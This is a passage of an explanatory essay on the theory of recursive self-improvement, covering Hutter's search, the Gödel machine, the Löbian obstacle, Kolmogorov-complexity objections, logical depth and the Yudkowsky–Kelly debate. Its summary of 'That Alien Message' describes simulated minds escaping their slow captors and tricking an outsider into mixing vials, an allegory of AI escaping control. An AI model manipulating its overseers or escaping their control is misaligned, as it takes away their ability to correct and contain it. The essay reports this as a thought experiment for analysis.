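Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any correct program, b(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d do not depend on x. The factor of 5 comes from the last process. If a program needs t steps, the run in which it finishes is less than 2t steps long, and all the shorter runs before it add up to less than another 2t. The total is less than 4t steps, which take less time at 80 per cent of full speed than 5t steps would at full speed. The middle term usually matters little for large inputs, because time limits tend to be simple formulas that are quick to calculate.

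The guarantee covers algorithms that nobody has discovered. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes time that grows as n^2.81. If there is a provably correct method that takes n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large enough matrices. Anyone could write down Hutter's algorithm today without knowing that method.

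The constant c makes this useless in practice. It includes the time needed to write out all the shorter proofs before reaching the right one, and it is more than 2^L, where L is the length of the right proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit on two lines of text, c is more than 10^300 steps. Real proofs that a program is both correct and fast are far longer. The algorithm also starts with an empty list each time, so it repeats the search for every new input.

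The theorem is more interesting as a statement about what is possible in principle. Hutter's algorithm is itself a short program, consisting of the specification and a fixed amount of extra code. Hutter points out that the fastest program for a problem is therefore also among the shortest that provably solve it, ignoring constants. A system can obtain a fast method without a long program or new information if it has a specification, axioms strong enough for the proof, and an enormous amount of time.

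### The Gödel machine

Neither Levin's search nor Hutter's can change its own way of searching, so both are stuck with their enormous constants. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a system that can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "strictest mathematical realization" of recursive self-improvement. It has four parts:

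- **An initial program** that works on the task or deals with the environment, however badly.
- **Axioms** that describe how the hardware works, the machine's own starting code, what its designers know about the environment, what each computation costs, and a utility function, which is a formula for success.
- **A proof searcher** that tries out programs for writing proofs, sharing time between them much as Levin's search does.
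- **A switching rule.** The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than carrying on with the old code.

A machine can contain a complete description of itself, although this may seem circular. Von Neumann had already shown one way to do this with his self-copying automaton, and writing a program that prints its own text is a standard exercise.

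One instruction in the proof searcher turns the current contents of part of the memory into a theorem, with no further proof. If the machine has run a program and the output is in memory, it can use that output as an established fact. Schmidhuber's reason is that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. The machine is literally learning from its own computations, and the instruction works the same way whether the program's input came from a sensor or was there from the start.

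Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". Keeping the old code includes continuing to search for better rewrites. A proof that switching now is better than keeping the old code therefore already covers anything that search might have found later. As a result, the machine accepts a small gain that rules out a larger one only if the larger one is not worth waiting for.

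"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim than it sounds. A rewrite that doubles the machine's speed can be globally optimal even if another would make it a thousand times faster, if the old searcher would take too long to find the faster one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything.

The design of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine assumes that success can be expressed in a formula and that the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms would let the machine prove anything, including that it should erase itself. But consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that a memory chip never fails, and it does, the machine may prove that a harmful change is an improvement. This is a small risk for a pure mathematics problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of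 two primes, and its reward is larger the sooner it succeeds. A robot, however, depends mostly on axioms about its environment, which its designers have to get from observation.

Some rewrites are easy to justify. If a subroutine of the proof searcher could run twice as fast, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worth the time it takes without calculating its exact expected utility. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so there may be real improvements that the machine can never prove. There will be many more that it cannot prove in the time it has. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This is not convincing, since people often adopt unproved changes because they seem to work, and so did Eurisko.

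*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit: no automatic test for accepting changes can approve every real improvement and reject everything else, if the proposed programs can refer to the test. Roughly, one can write a program that looks up the test's verdict on that program, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The result does not apply when the list of proposals is finite and each evaluation has a time limit, as in any actual machine. Schmidhuber had made a similar point about an older theorem of this type, which concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine has a limited life and meets a limited number of events.

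In practice, it is hard to find any useful proofs. *Gödel Machines* contains no experiments. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) drops the demand for proof and lets a system change itself when statistical tests show an improvement on a chosen measure. All its changes together must stay within a fixed allowance of risk. Without proof, the system sometimes accepts a change for the worse. The paper's experiments, on artificial problems, measure how often this happens and how many good changes the system misses.

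### The Löbian obstacle

A system that requires proof has a further problem when it tries to build a system that reasons as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, which can do the same in turn, as identical tiles cover a floor.

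Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent can't know in advance which proofs the successor will find, or there would be little point in building it. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is safe. This means T must prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every statement φ that says an action is safe.

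This seems a modest thing to ask, since the agent already acts on proofs in T. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

If a formal system T could guarantee that its proofs of 1 = 2 are reliable, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 1 = 2. As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explains, a consistent system can therefore give such guarantees only for statements that it proves anyway, and never for its reasoning as a whole.

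The agent can often prove that a weaker system is reliable. It could then approve a successor with fewer axioms, which could approve one with fewer still. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, the kind of decline von Neumann set out to avoid. Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

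One of several proposed ways around the obstacle is to change the logic. Löb's theorem follows only if the notion of proof (or of knowledge, or belief) obeys certain rules. *Löb-Safe Logics* sets out these rules so that a designer can drop one, though the agent then loses a principle of reasoning that looks harmless.

Another option is to give the successor less power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using it only as an assistant that looks for proofs and never acts. The original agent can then check each proof, so it needs no general guarantee. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting part of the code off limits. Lenat did something similar with Eurisko because its heuristics kept altering their own scores.

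A third proposal is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results on this question for agents that maximise expected utility. They show that the approach can work under certain conditions, but a design is still some way off.

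The obstacle matters most when a successor will take actions that nobody can check or undo, which is why people concerned with AI safety have studied it. It matters much less for whether a closed system can get better at solving problems. If the successor's job is to factor numbers, for example, its predecessor can check the answers by multiplying the factors. The obstacle also doesn't block every rewrite. A machine can prove that two pieces of code always give the same output without having to prove that its whole system of reasoning is sound.

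### Wang's model of self-improvement

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) uses a model simple enough to count how many steps self-improvement should take, a number that none of the results above gives. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the target. Each program only generates other programs from the set, with fixed probabilities. The system starts with one program, which generates another. If the new program has a better score, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the old one generates another.

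The score measures the expected number of steps from a given program to the target if the system follows these same rules. A good program is one that leads quickly to better ones, regardless of what else it does well, so the model captures getting "better at getting better".

In Wang's small example, program 2 generates the target three times in four, so reaching the target from there takes 4/3 steps on average. Program 3 generates the target one time in four, so waiting for it to do so would take 4 steps on average. But program 3 also generates program 2 one time in four, and a system that accepts this as an improvement needs only 8/3 steps on average. Moving to a program that is better at searching saves a third of the steps.

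Wang then ran simulations on sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The starting program chose at random among all of them, while every other program could generate only a random selection of 10 to 100. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. In 100 runs on one set of a million programs, the system reached the target every time.

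The system in the simulation already had the score of every program, and the result leaves out the time needed to compute them. Wang notes that working out the scores took longer than trying every program in the set to find the best one. The simulation therefore doesn't show that real self-improvement would be much more efficient than trying programs one at a time, which takes twice as long whenever the set doubles.

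The random links between programs probably help as well, because a few steps are usually enough to get from any point to any other in a large random network. But small changes to a real program mostly give similar programs or broken ones, as Lenat found with AM, and there may be no short chain of improvements from an ordinary program to an excellent one.

The model shows that self-improvement can be fast if a system has a good enough measure of which programs are better at finding programs. In practice the system would have to estimate this. One way, which Wang suggests as a next step, is to give each program small design tasks with checkable results. Such estimates would be noisy and sometimes wrong, and Wang did not test how this would affect the logarithmic result.

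## The argument from algorithmic information, 2008 to 2023

Wang's model assumes that a better program exists and that the system can generate it. According to an objection that dates back at least to 2008, the second assumption is false for any closed system. A program cannot print another program of much greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own, and proponents of the objection conclude that no program can produce anything more intelligent than itself.

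### Mahoney and @atroyn

In June 2008 Matt Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines, whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He wanted a simulated environment in which simple agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and survive according to a test they did not choose, and agents that receive outside advice on how to improve. He knew of no such model, and asked why anyone should then believe that humans were about to start the process (Mahoney 2008, *Is there a model for RSI?*).

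His first argument against it was a single sentence: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. His second argument was that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

Three months later Mahoney proposed a definition, in a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008). He wrote that recursive self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start". The agents must know their goal and be able to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. He excluded machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, and economic growth because he thought they all involve a mismatch of goals. For example, a teacher and a student want different things, and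 evolution favours whatever reproduces best, while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive.

This definition limits the term to closed systems. A robot that observed the world and redesigned its own way of learning would not qualify, however capable it became. The limit is a choice of terminology and is not evidence about what machines can do. The definition also fits Mahoney's own examples of self-improvement rather badly. They include books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers, but chip designers get outside information by measuring test chips, and people who write about writing have usually gotten it by seeing readers lose interest.

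In 2023 a Twitter user, @atroyn, set out a fuller argument of the same kind. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of it:

- Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
- Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
- A more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
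- To improve itself, a program would have to print a program more complex than itself, which is impossible.

The claim about what a program can print is nearly right. The claim that more intelligence requires more complexity is where the argument fails.

### How much complexity a closed system can gain

Suppose that a program p prints another program, q. Take the shortest program that prints p, and put a short wrapper in front of it with these instructions: run what follows to get the text of p, then run p. The wrapper and the shortest program for p together print q. Their combined length is K(p) plus the length of the wrapper, c, so

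K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

The wrapper might take a few hundred bits, and it is the same for every p and q.

Mahoney's sentence leaves out the constant, and Peter de Blanc pointed out on the list that the claim is false without it. He imagined a machine that builds copies of itself and adds one to a model number stored in each new copy. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, and the earliest such descendant is more complex than its own parent. McCabe (2008), in the same thread, agreed and gave the correct theorem, which is that the complexity of a function's output is at most the sum of the complexities of the function and its input, plus a small constant.

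This looks like a loophole. If the wrapper is 500 bits long and each generation can add 500 bits, a million generations could add 500 million. In fact they cannot, because one wrapper is enough for all of them. It runs p, then runs the program that p prints, and carries on like this n times. To do so it needs only p and the number n:

K(nth descendant) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c

The same bound holds for a program that rewrites itself in place. The wrapper simulates n steps of the computation and prints whatever is then in memory.

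The number of steps, n, takes few bits to write down. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) uses a code that can write any whole number n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits, including the information about where the number ends. For n = 10^20, this is 66.4 + 12.1 + 1, or about 80 bits. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than 3,000 years to run 10^20 steps, and at the end its memory would contain at most 80 bits more algorithmic information than at the start, plus the constant.

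Even those 80 bits only record how long the program has been running. A program that prints a 1 at every step will have printed a million 1s after a million steps. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that this string is about as complex as the number 1,000,000. De Blanc's machine also gains what the bound allows, but its only gain is a larger model number.

For an open system, the wrapper also needs a record of everything the system has observed, o. It feeds o to the program and prints the contents of memory when the observations run out:

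K(final state) ≤ K(p) + K(o) + c

A million coin tosses can now add a million bits. Mahoney estimated that a human brain learns about 10^9 bits, while the genetic information that produces it is only about 10^7 bits. If the learned bits don't compress much, about 99 per cent of what an adult knows must have come from outside. McCabe thought the issue was moot because the input to any real device is hugely complex. But most of that complexity may be useless. For example, a camera pointed at a blank wall supplies plenty of algorithmic information, but nearly all of it is sensor noise.

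Mahoney's paper on the subject, which Yampolskiy summarises, defines a goal as a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time. A recursively self-improving program prints a successor that pursues the same goal more successfully, the successor prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The formula above gives the same result, because K(p) and c stay the same and K(n) is only slightly more than log₂ n.

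The paper does not show that closed self-improvement is impossible. When Mahoney announced a draft in September 2008, he said he had also written a "rather trivial" program that recursively improves itself. Two days later he conceded that his definitions could not distinguish such a program from an ordinary one whose output would get better if it ran longer. He took this to be a defect in the definitions, but it may equally be a sign that running time matters more here than complexity.

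### Does a better program have to be more complex?

Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* answers the argument with several thought experiments. In one, a sealed computer simulates an artificial biology. It puts 10^44 organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, through a competition and prints the winner after a fixed number of generations. The winner cannot be more complex than the program that specifies the competition, because that program is itself a description of the winner. But the winner may be enormously better at competing than anything in the first generation.

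Suppose somebody outside the simulation makes a few million random changes to its organisms. The complexity of the whole system rises sharply, although almost none of the changes will help. Changes made for a purpose would raise it less, because the purpose would provide a shorter description of them. The quickest way to increase a system's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore to damage it at random. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person swallowing a bucket of random bits, which would also increase that person's complexity.

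In a larger version of the experiment, a short program, perhaps 400 bits long, simulates an entire universe. Life evolves there, invents science and spreads between galaxies, forming a vast civilisation that accumulates knowledge over an immense time. All of this still has a complexity of about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program is far more complex, because specifying one particular human brain takes many more than 400 bits. Yet nobody would conclude that the programmer is more intelligent than the civilisation. The figure of 400 bits is a guess, since nobody knows how short the laws and starting conditions of such a universe could be, but the argument would work just as well with several million bits.

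The 2023 reply to @atroyn argues similarly that a flawed predictor can be more complex than an ideal one. An ideal predictor is fairly easy to specify by its prior and a method of approximating the calculations. An exact description of a flawed predictor must also include the particular mistakes it makes after particular observations. Suppose a 5,000-bit program forecasts rain well, and someone adds a million random bits that determine on which of the next million days it reverses its forecast. The new program is about 200 times as complex, and its forecasts are worthless.

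One commenter on the reply gave an example in which the simpler program is better for a more ordinary reason. Two programs predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measurements of the path and draws straight lines between them. The other stores only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program contains less data and makes better predictions.

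Another commenter suggested that @atroyn had something narrower in mind. Suppose that p is the shortest program that predicts the world to a certain standard. A program that predicts better also meets that standard, so it must be at least as long as p. This is correct, but it applies only to a program that is already as short as possible for its ability, and people are very unlikely to write such a program as a first version. Even the shortest program might make its predictions by writing a better program, running it, having that one write a still better one, and so on, which most people would call recursive self-improvement.

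Mahoney's second argument, which does not mention complexity, is that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a program defined as unable to solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program was able to solve the problem after all. Yudkowsky compares this kind of argument to saying that Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist. The proof is right if time and memory are unlimited, but its definition of "able" ignores how long anything takes.

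The part about testing is harder to dismiss, because an agent has to know which of its possible successors are better. Mahoney returned to this on 20 June 2008, considering tests that are hard to pass but easy to mark, such as factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems, or finding a smaller program that prints a given snapshot of Wikipedia. He noted that nobody had proved any such problem was hard, so solving one shows only that an agent is slightly better than those who have tried and failed. He also thought that picking out hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

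These are good reasons to doubt that an agent could certify unlimited improvement in advance, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could improve. To choose between itself and a modified copy, an agent needs problems on which the two perform differently, and those problems don't have to be provably hard. The scientist in the room compared two factoring programs this way, using sixty-digit numbers.

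### Ceilings that no closed system passes

A more complex program is not necessarily more intelligent. A better version of the objection is that some abilities require a complex program, so a closed system that starts out too simple can never have them. Legg proved the clearest theorem of this kind.

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads the bits of an endless sequence so far and guesses the next one. It "learns to predict" a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. Legg gives it as much time, memory and data as it wants, and considers only sequences that some program can generate. The theorem states that

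if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence that p always predicts wrongly. Each bit is the opposite of what p predicts after seeing the previous bits. The sequence can be described by p and an instruction to reverse its predictions, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so p must be nearly that complex too. Random guessing doesn't avoid this result, because a similar construction keeps a probabilistic predictor's accuracy close to 50%.

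Together with the bound on closed systems, this means that a closed system that starts with a million bits of complexity will never build a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to 1.1 million bits, even if it runs for 10^20 steps.

The theorem's limit may not be noticeable in practice. It concerns the ability to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but a very simple predictor can learn some sequences at every level of complexity. For example, a program that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds on a billion random bits followed by endless zeros. More importantly, Legg shows that the difficult sequences are practically impossible to compute. Consider a predictor that has seen n bits. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those whose output matches what it has seen, and predicts whatever the first of them prints next. This predictor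 has a small fixed size, yet it can learn any sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. If it can't learn a sequence, every program that generates that sequence must exceed this time limit again and again, and the limit is already more than 10^30 steps by the hundredth bit. Legg notes that one can replace 2^n with a function that grows much faster, such as 2^(2^n).

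So one short program can in principle learn every sequence that anyone will ever be able to generate. It would be hopelessly slow, but the obstacle would be a lack of time rather than a lack of complexity.

Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits what a system can prove. If a set of axioms and a program for checking proofs take up 10,000 bits together, another program could use them to go through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, and then print that string. This program would need the 10,000 bits and perhaps another thousand for instructions. If it ever printed a string, it would be an 11,000-bit description of something whose complexity is over 20,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So, if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 20,000 bits, even though nearly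 every string of a million bits has a complexity far above that.

A closed system can adopt new axioms, but it does so by following its original program. That program therefore describes everything the system will ever prove, so the limit barely changes. Legg uses the same kind of proof to show that a system of axioms can identify predictors only up to a certain power. More powerful predictors exist, but the axioms cannot prove that any particular program is one. Legg estimates that reasonable axioms reach this limit at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

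A similar limit applies to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a solver answers correctly for every program up to N bits long. One can then write a program that contains the solver, runs it on the program's own text, and does the opposite of what the solver predicts. The solver must fail on this program, which is only slightly longer than the solver, so N can be at most the solver's complexity plus a constant.

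Some solvers do come close to this limit. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin recalls an observation by Janis Barzdin that explains how. Among all the programs of up to N bits that eventually stop, one takes the longest. A solver that contains this program can run it and count the steps. Any other program of up to N bits that is still running after that many steps will never stop. The solver is little more than N bits long, but no computation can identify which program to put in it. Legg's most economical predictors have the same problem, because they must contain the number of programs up to a certain length that go on producing output forever.

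To rise above these ceilings, a system would therefore need more complexity of the right kind. Chaitin defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses will stop. Its first N binary digits are enough to settle the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits, but they look exactly like coin tosses. A system that took in N random bits would gain as much complexity as if it had learned N digits of Omega, but it would almost certainly be no better at the halting problem. Yudkowsky therefore calls it a non sequitur to infer that adding complexity makes a better solver from the fact that a solver for all programs of up to N bits must have a complexity of about N.

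### Why observation does not raise these ceilings

One might expect the scientist with the telescope to do better here than the scientist in the room, because the ceilings depend on complexity and the world has plenty of it.

Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes to show whether each program will stop. An observer could use it to solve the halting problem, but only by trusting it. The observer can in principle confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting, but often cannot confirm that a program never stops. If the universe runs on computable laws, no light in it can be correct for all programs, since a universe containing such a light would be a program that solves the halting problem, which no program can do.

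A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have within a given number of steps, together with its own reactions. The list would include seeing a brilliant proof written across the sky and being convinced by it. Writing the list would not increase the system's complexity, and would give the system any justified mathematical belief that the real experience would have given it.

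Levin reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the world is computable. His argument uses mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two things together instead of separately:

I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b)

A string a contains nearly all the information in a string b if both are copies of the same novel, and almost none if they are independent records of coin tosses. Levin proved in the 1970s that no computation on a can increase its information about b by more than a constant. Chance hardly helps either, because the probability that a string of coin tosses contains k bits of information about a particular sequence such as Omega is roughly 2^-k, or about one in 10^15 for 50 bits.

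To extend these theorems about computation and randomness to the physical world, Levin assumes what he calls the Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and someone can find another in the world by following k bits of directions. According to the postulate, the two sequences share fewer than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. Because all the world's mathematical publications are easy to find, it follows that they contain very little information about the complete sequence of truths of arithmetic. They can still contain any number of theorems, since a computer could have found those by going through all possible proofs.

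Levin directed this argument against Gödel, who suggested in 1961 that mathematicians keep recognizing new axioms as evident, in a way that no machine can imitate, and that they might eventually settle every clear yes-or-no question by doing so. Levin proves that any complete set of answers to a certain class of n-bit questions must contain nearly n bits of information about one specific sequence. If the postulate is true, mathematicians have no more access to that information than machines do.

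Nobody can prove the postulate. Levin compares it to the principle that one cannot generate power from uniform heat, which is also unprovable but has strong arguments behind it. The arguments for the postulate are good too, because every physical process we understand consists of deterministic and random steps, and neither kind adds information of this sort. Anyone who rejects the postulate has to suppose that nature contains a source of uncomputable mathematical truth and that we could recognise it.

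The ceilings are therefore real, but they are the same for both scientists, so they give no reason to think that leaving the room would help with mathematics in principle. Yudkowsky also points out how high they are. He agrees that a mind without senses could not work out the hundredth Busy Beaver number, the longest that any machine with a hundred internal states can run before it stops, but by the same reasoning, neither could his simulated civilisation of many galaxies.

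@atroyn is right that no successor the scientist in the room might build could predict how a coin tossed in the street will land. But a system with that limit can still get steadily better at using what it knows.

### Running time and logical depth

Almost all the strange-sounding arguments in this debate sound strange because they ignore time. Given enough time, a closed system could list all its possible experiences and find among them one of seeing the proof written in the sky. But if each experience were only 1,000 bits long, the list would have about 10^301 entries, so a real scientist in a closed room would benefit greatly from being given the proof.

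Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, calls this situation "the irony of inscrutability": having information but being unable to use it for lack of computing power. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist at IBM, had already developed a measure of what is missing. He calls it logical depth, and he summarises it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Roughly, the depth of an object is the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce it. The exact definition has two parameters:

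x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits.

Bennett compares a program that outputs x to an explanation of how x came about. If the program can be compressed by s bits, the explanation contains s bits of arbitrary assumptions. An object is deep if every explanation that gives it a short history is arbitrary in this way.

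A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, because a program that lists the tosses prints them quickly and cannot be compressed. A million 1s are also shallow, because a very short program prints them quickly. A third example is a table that shows whether White can force a win from each of a million chess positions with most of the pieces still on the board. A program that lists the answers is fast, but it is about a million bits long. A much shorter program, perhaps 50,000 bits, could contain the rules of chess, a method for generating the positions, and instructions to search every line of play to the end, but it would take longer than the lifetime of the sun to print the table. The fast program can therefore be compressed by about 950,000 bits, which makes the table deep unless a short program can solve chess quickly.

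The table and the short program have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. In that sense, someone who has the short program already has all the answers. But a player with three minutes to choose a move can use only the table. Bennett would call the short program "ambitious", because it starts a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has completed it.

Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A slow process can, even in a closed system. Bennett's example is a simple cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. It starts from a regular pattern with one defect and produces an increasingly intricate history, with no input and no randomness. He also imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's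 history with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The plants and animals of that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but they would be about as deep as ours. The winner of Yudkowsky's sealed tournament could be deep in the same way.

This also helps to explain why outside help can be valuable even when it contains no new information. Bennett describes a flask of sterile broth. Adding a single bacterium hardly changes the broth's energy but greatly increases its organised complexity, and the broth is soon full of bacteria. Without that bacterium, it would almost certainly stay sterile. A book of results given to the scientist in the room could have a similar effect. If every result follows from the archive, the book adds almost nothing to K, but it may save a century of calculation that a closed system would have to do itself.

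Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. The chess table would hardly count, because it contains answers only to the questions listed in it. A good general method for evaluating positions would come closer. Omega contains the answers to a vast number of mathematical questions, but it does not qualify because extracting them takes so long that having it saves no time.

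Depth is not a measure of intelligence. The cellular automaton becomes deep without becoming good at anything, and a computer could spend a thousand years calculating a deep result that nobody needs. The automaton also becomes shallow again after an extremely long time, when its states have lost nearly all trace of their history. Depth cannot be measured reliably either, since it takes enormous effort to prove that an object is deep, and no proof can show that it is shallow. Depth is useful here because a closed system can gain it from K without limit while its algorithmic information hardly changes.

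Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, accept that processing cannot create information that was absent from the inputs, but argue that with finite resources, different representations and search procedures make different parts of the same information accessible. They are sceptical about self-improvement for a different reason. A system that only learns to reproduce its own output has no standard for judging whether a change is better, so it needs an independent check. They accept that in formal subjects a proof checker or an executable specification can provide this check without experiments, and a closed system may have either from the start.

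In his reply to Mahoney, Denis described the most common problem in programming as turning a program that would take far too much time and memory into one that does the same job with little of either. The faster program need not be more complex than the slow one, so the bound on Kolmogorov complexity does not prevent a closed system from finding it. Levin complexity does reflect the difference, because it counts running time. AlphaZero taught itself Go by playing against itself. If its random choices come from a pseudorandom generator, its Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same after ten million games as after one, because the two descriptions differ only in the number of games. The version with ten million games behind it is still much more useful to someone who wants to play Go without waiting for the training to run.

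## Thinking against experiment, 2008 to 2023

Most scientific questions are harder for a closed system than finding a faster way to solve an equation, but less hopeless than working out the result of a coin toss in the street. The evidence already collected usually bears on the answer without obviously settling it. In 2008 two writers gave opposite accounts of how far an excellent mind could get from such evidence by thinking alone.

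### An alien message and "thinkism"

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story with a moral. On a world where the average IQ is 140, people notice that every second one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Read as ones and zeros, the changes form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The message is about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive, after which the stars stop flickering for ten years.

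Physicists and cryptographers spend the time looking for structure. To test their theories, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive, one that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it is the state of a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of a second grid confirm the projection theory, and by the fifth grid people can predict almost everything in advance. Their world turns out to be a simulation run by dim and very slow beings. The people inside escape within three of those beings' days, or half a billion years in the simulation.

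Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be close to what humans achieve.

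The story also shows how much a little new data can help. The best minds on the planet study 4.2 million bits for ten years but can't choose between two theories until they receive 128 more. Later they learn a lot from reading about their captors' experiments, and they have to trick someone outside into mixing some vials before they can build anything.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, took the other side in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that clever enough thinking can solve any problem. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for a nanotechnology factory two days later.

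Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell, so experiments on ageing take months or years however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they simulate, but somebody still has to check them against the real things, which run at their normal speed. He grants that AI will speed up science and generate questions that no human would ask.

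His point about time is strong. He is less convincing when he says that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions from the existing literature, because he gives no reason to think that people have already extracted most of what the literature implies. Protein folding has since become a test case. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It learned from protein shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and this experimental data held far more information than anyone had extracted from it.

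### Twenty questions

Suppose that exactly one of 1,048,576 (2^20) hypotheses is true, all are equally likely, and each experiment answers one yes-or-no question. A scientist whose questions always split the remaining hypotheses in half has 524,288 left after one answer, 262,144 after two, and one after 20.

No scientist, however clever, can guarantee finding the right one of 2^20 hypotheses in fewer than 20 yes-or-no experiments, because 19 answers can come out in only 2^19 different ways. Someone has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right the first time, but no strategy brings the average below 20. Testing the hypotheses one by one takes about 524,000 experiments on average.

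If each experiment takes a month and the scientist runs them in sequence, halving takes 20 months and testing one by one takes about 43,700 years. Kelly is right that thinking cannot reduce the number of experiments below 20. Yudkowsky is also right that a method can use tens of thousands of times as many experiments as the minimum without anybody noticing.

Thought can reduce the waiting, though. If each hypothesis has a 20-digit binary number, each experiment can test whether one particular digit of the correct hypothesis's number is a 1. No experiment depends on the results of the others, so 20 laboratories could finish in a month, but they would still need 20 answers.

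The scientist needs all 20 experiments only if the hypotheses are still equally likely after as much thinking as possible, and often they are not. A long calculation may show that a theory conflicts with an old measurement that nobody had thought relevant. If calculations like this eliminate all but 32 of the hypotheses, the scientist needs only five experiments. The scientist in the locked room can do all of the calculations but still can't run those five experiments.

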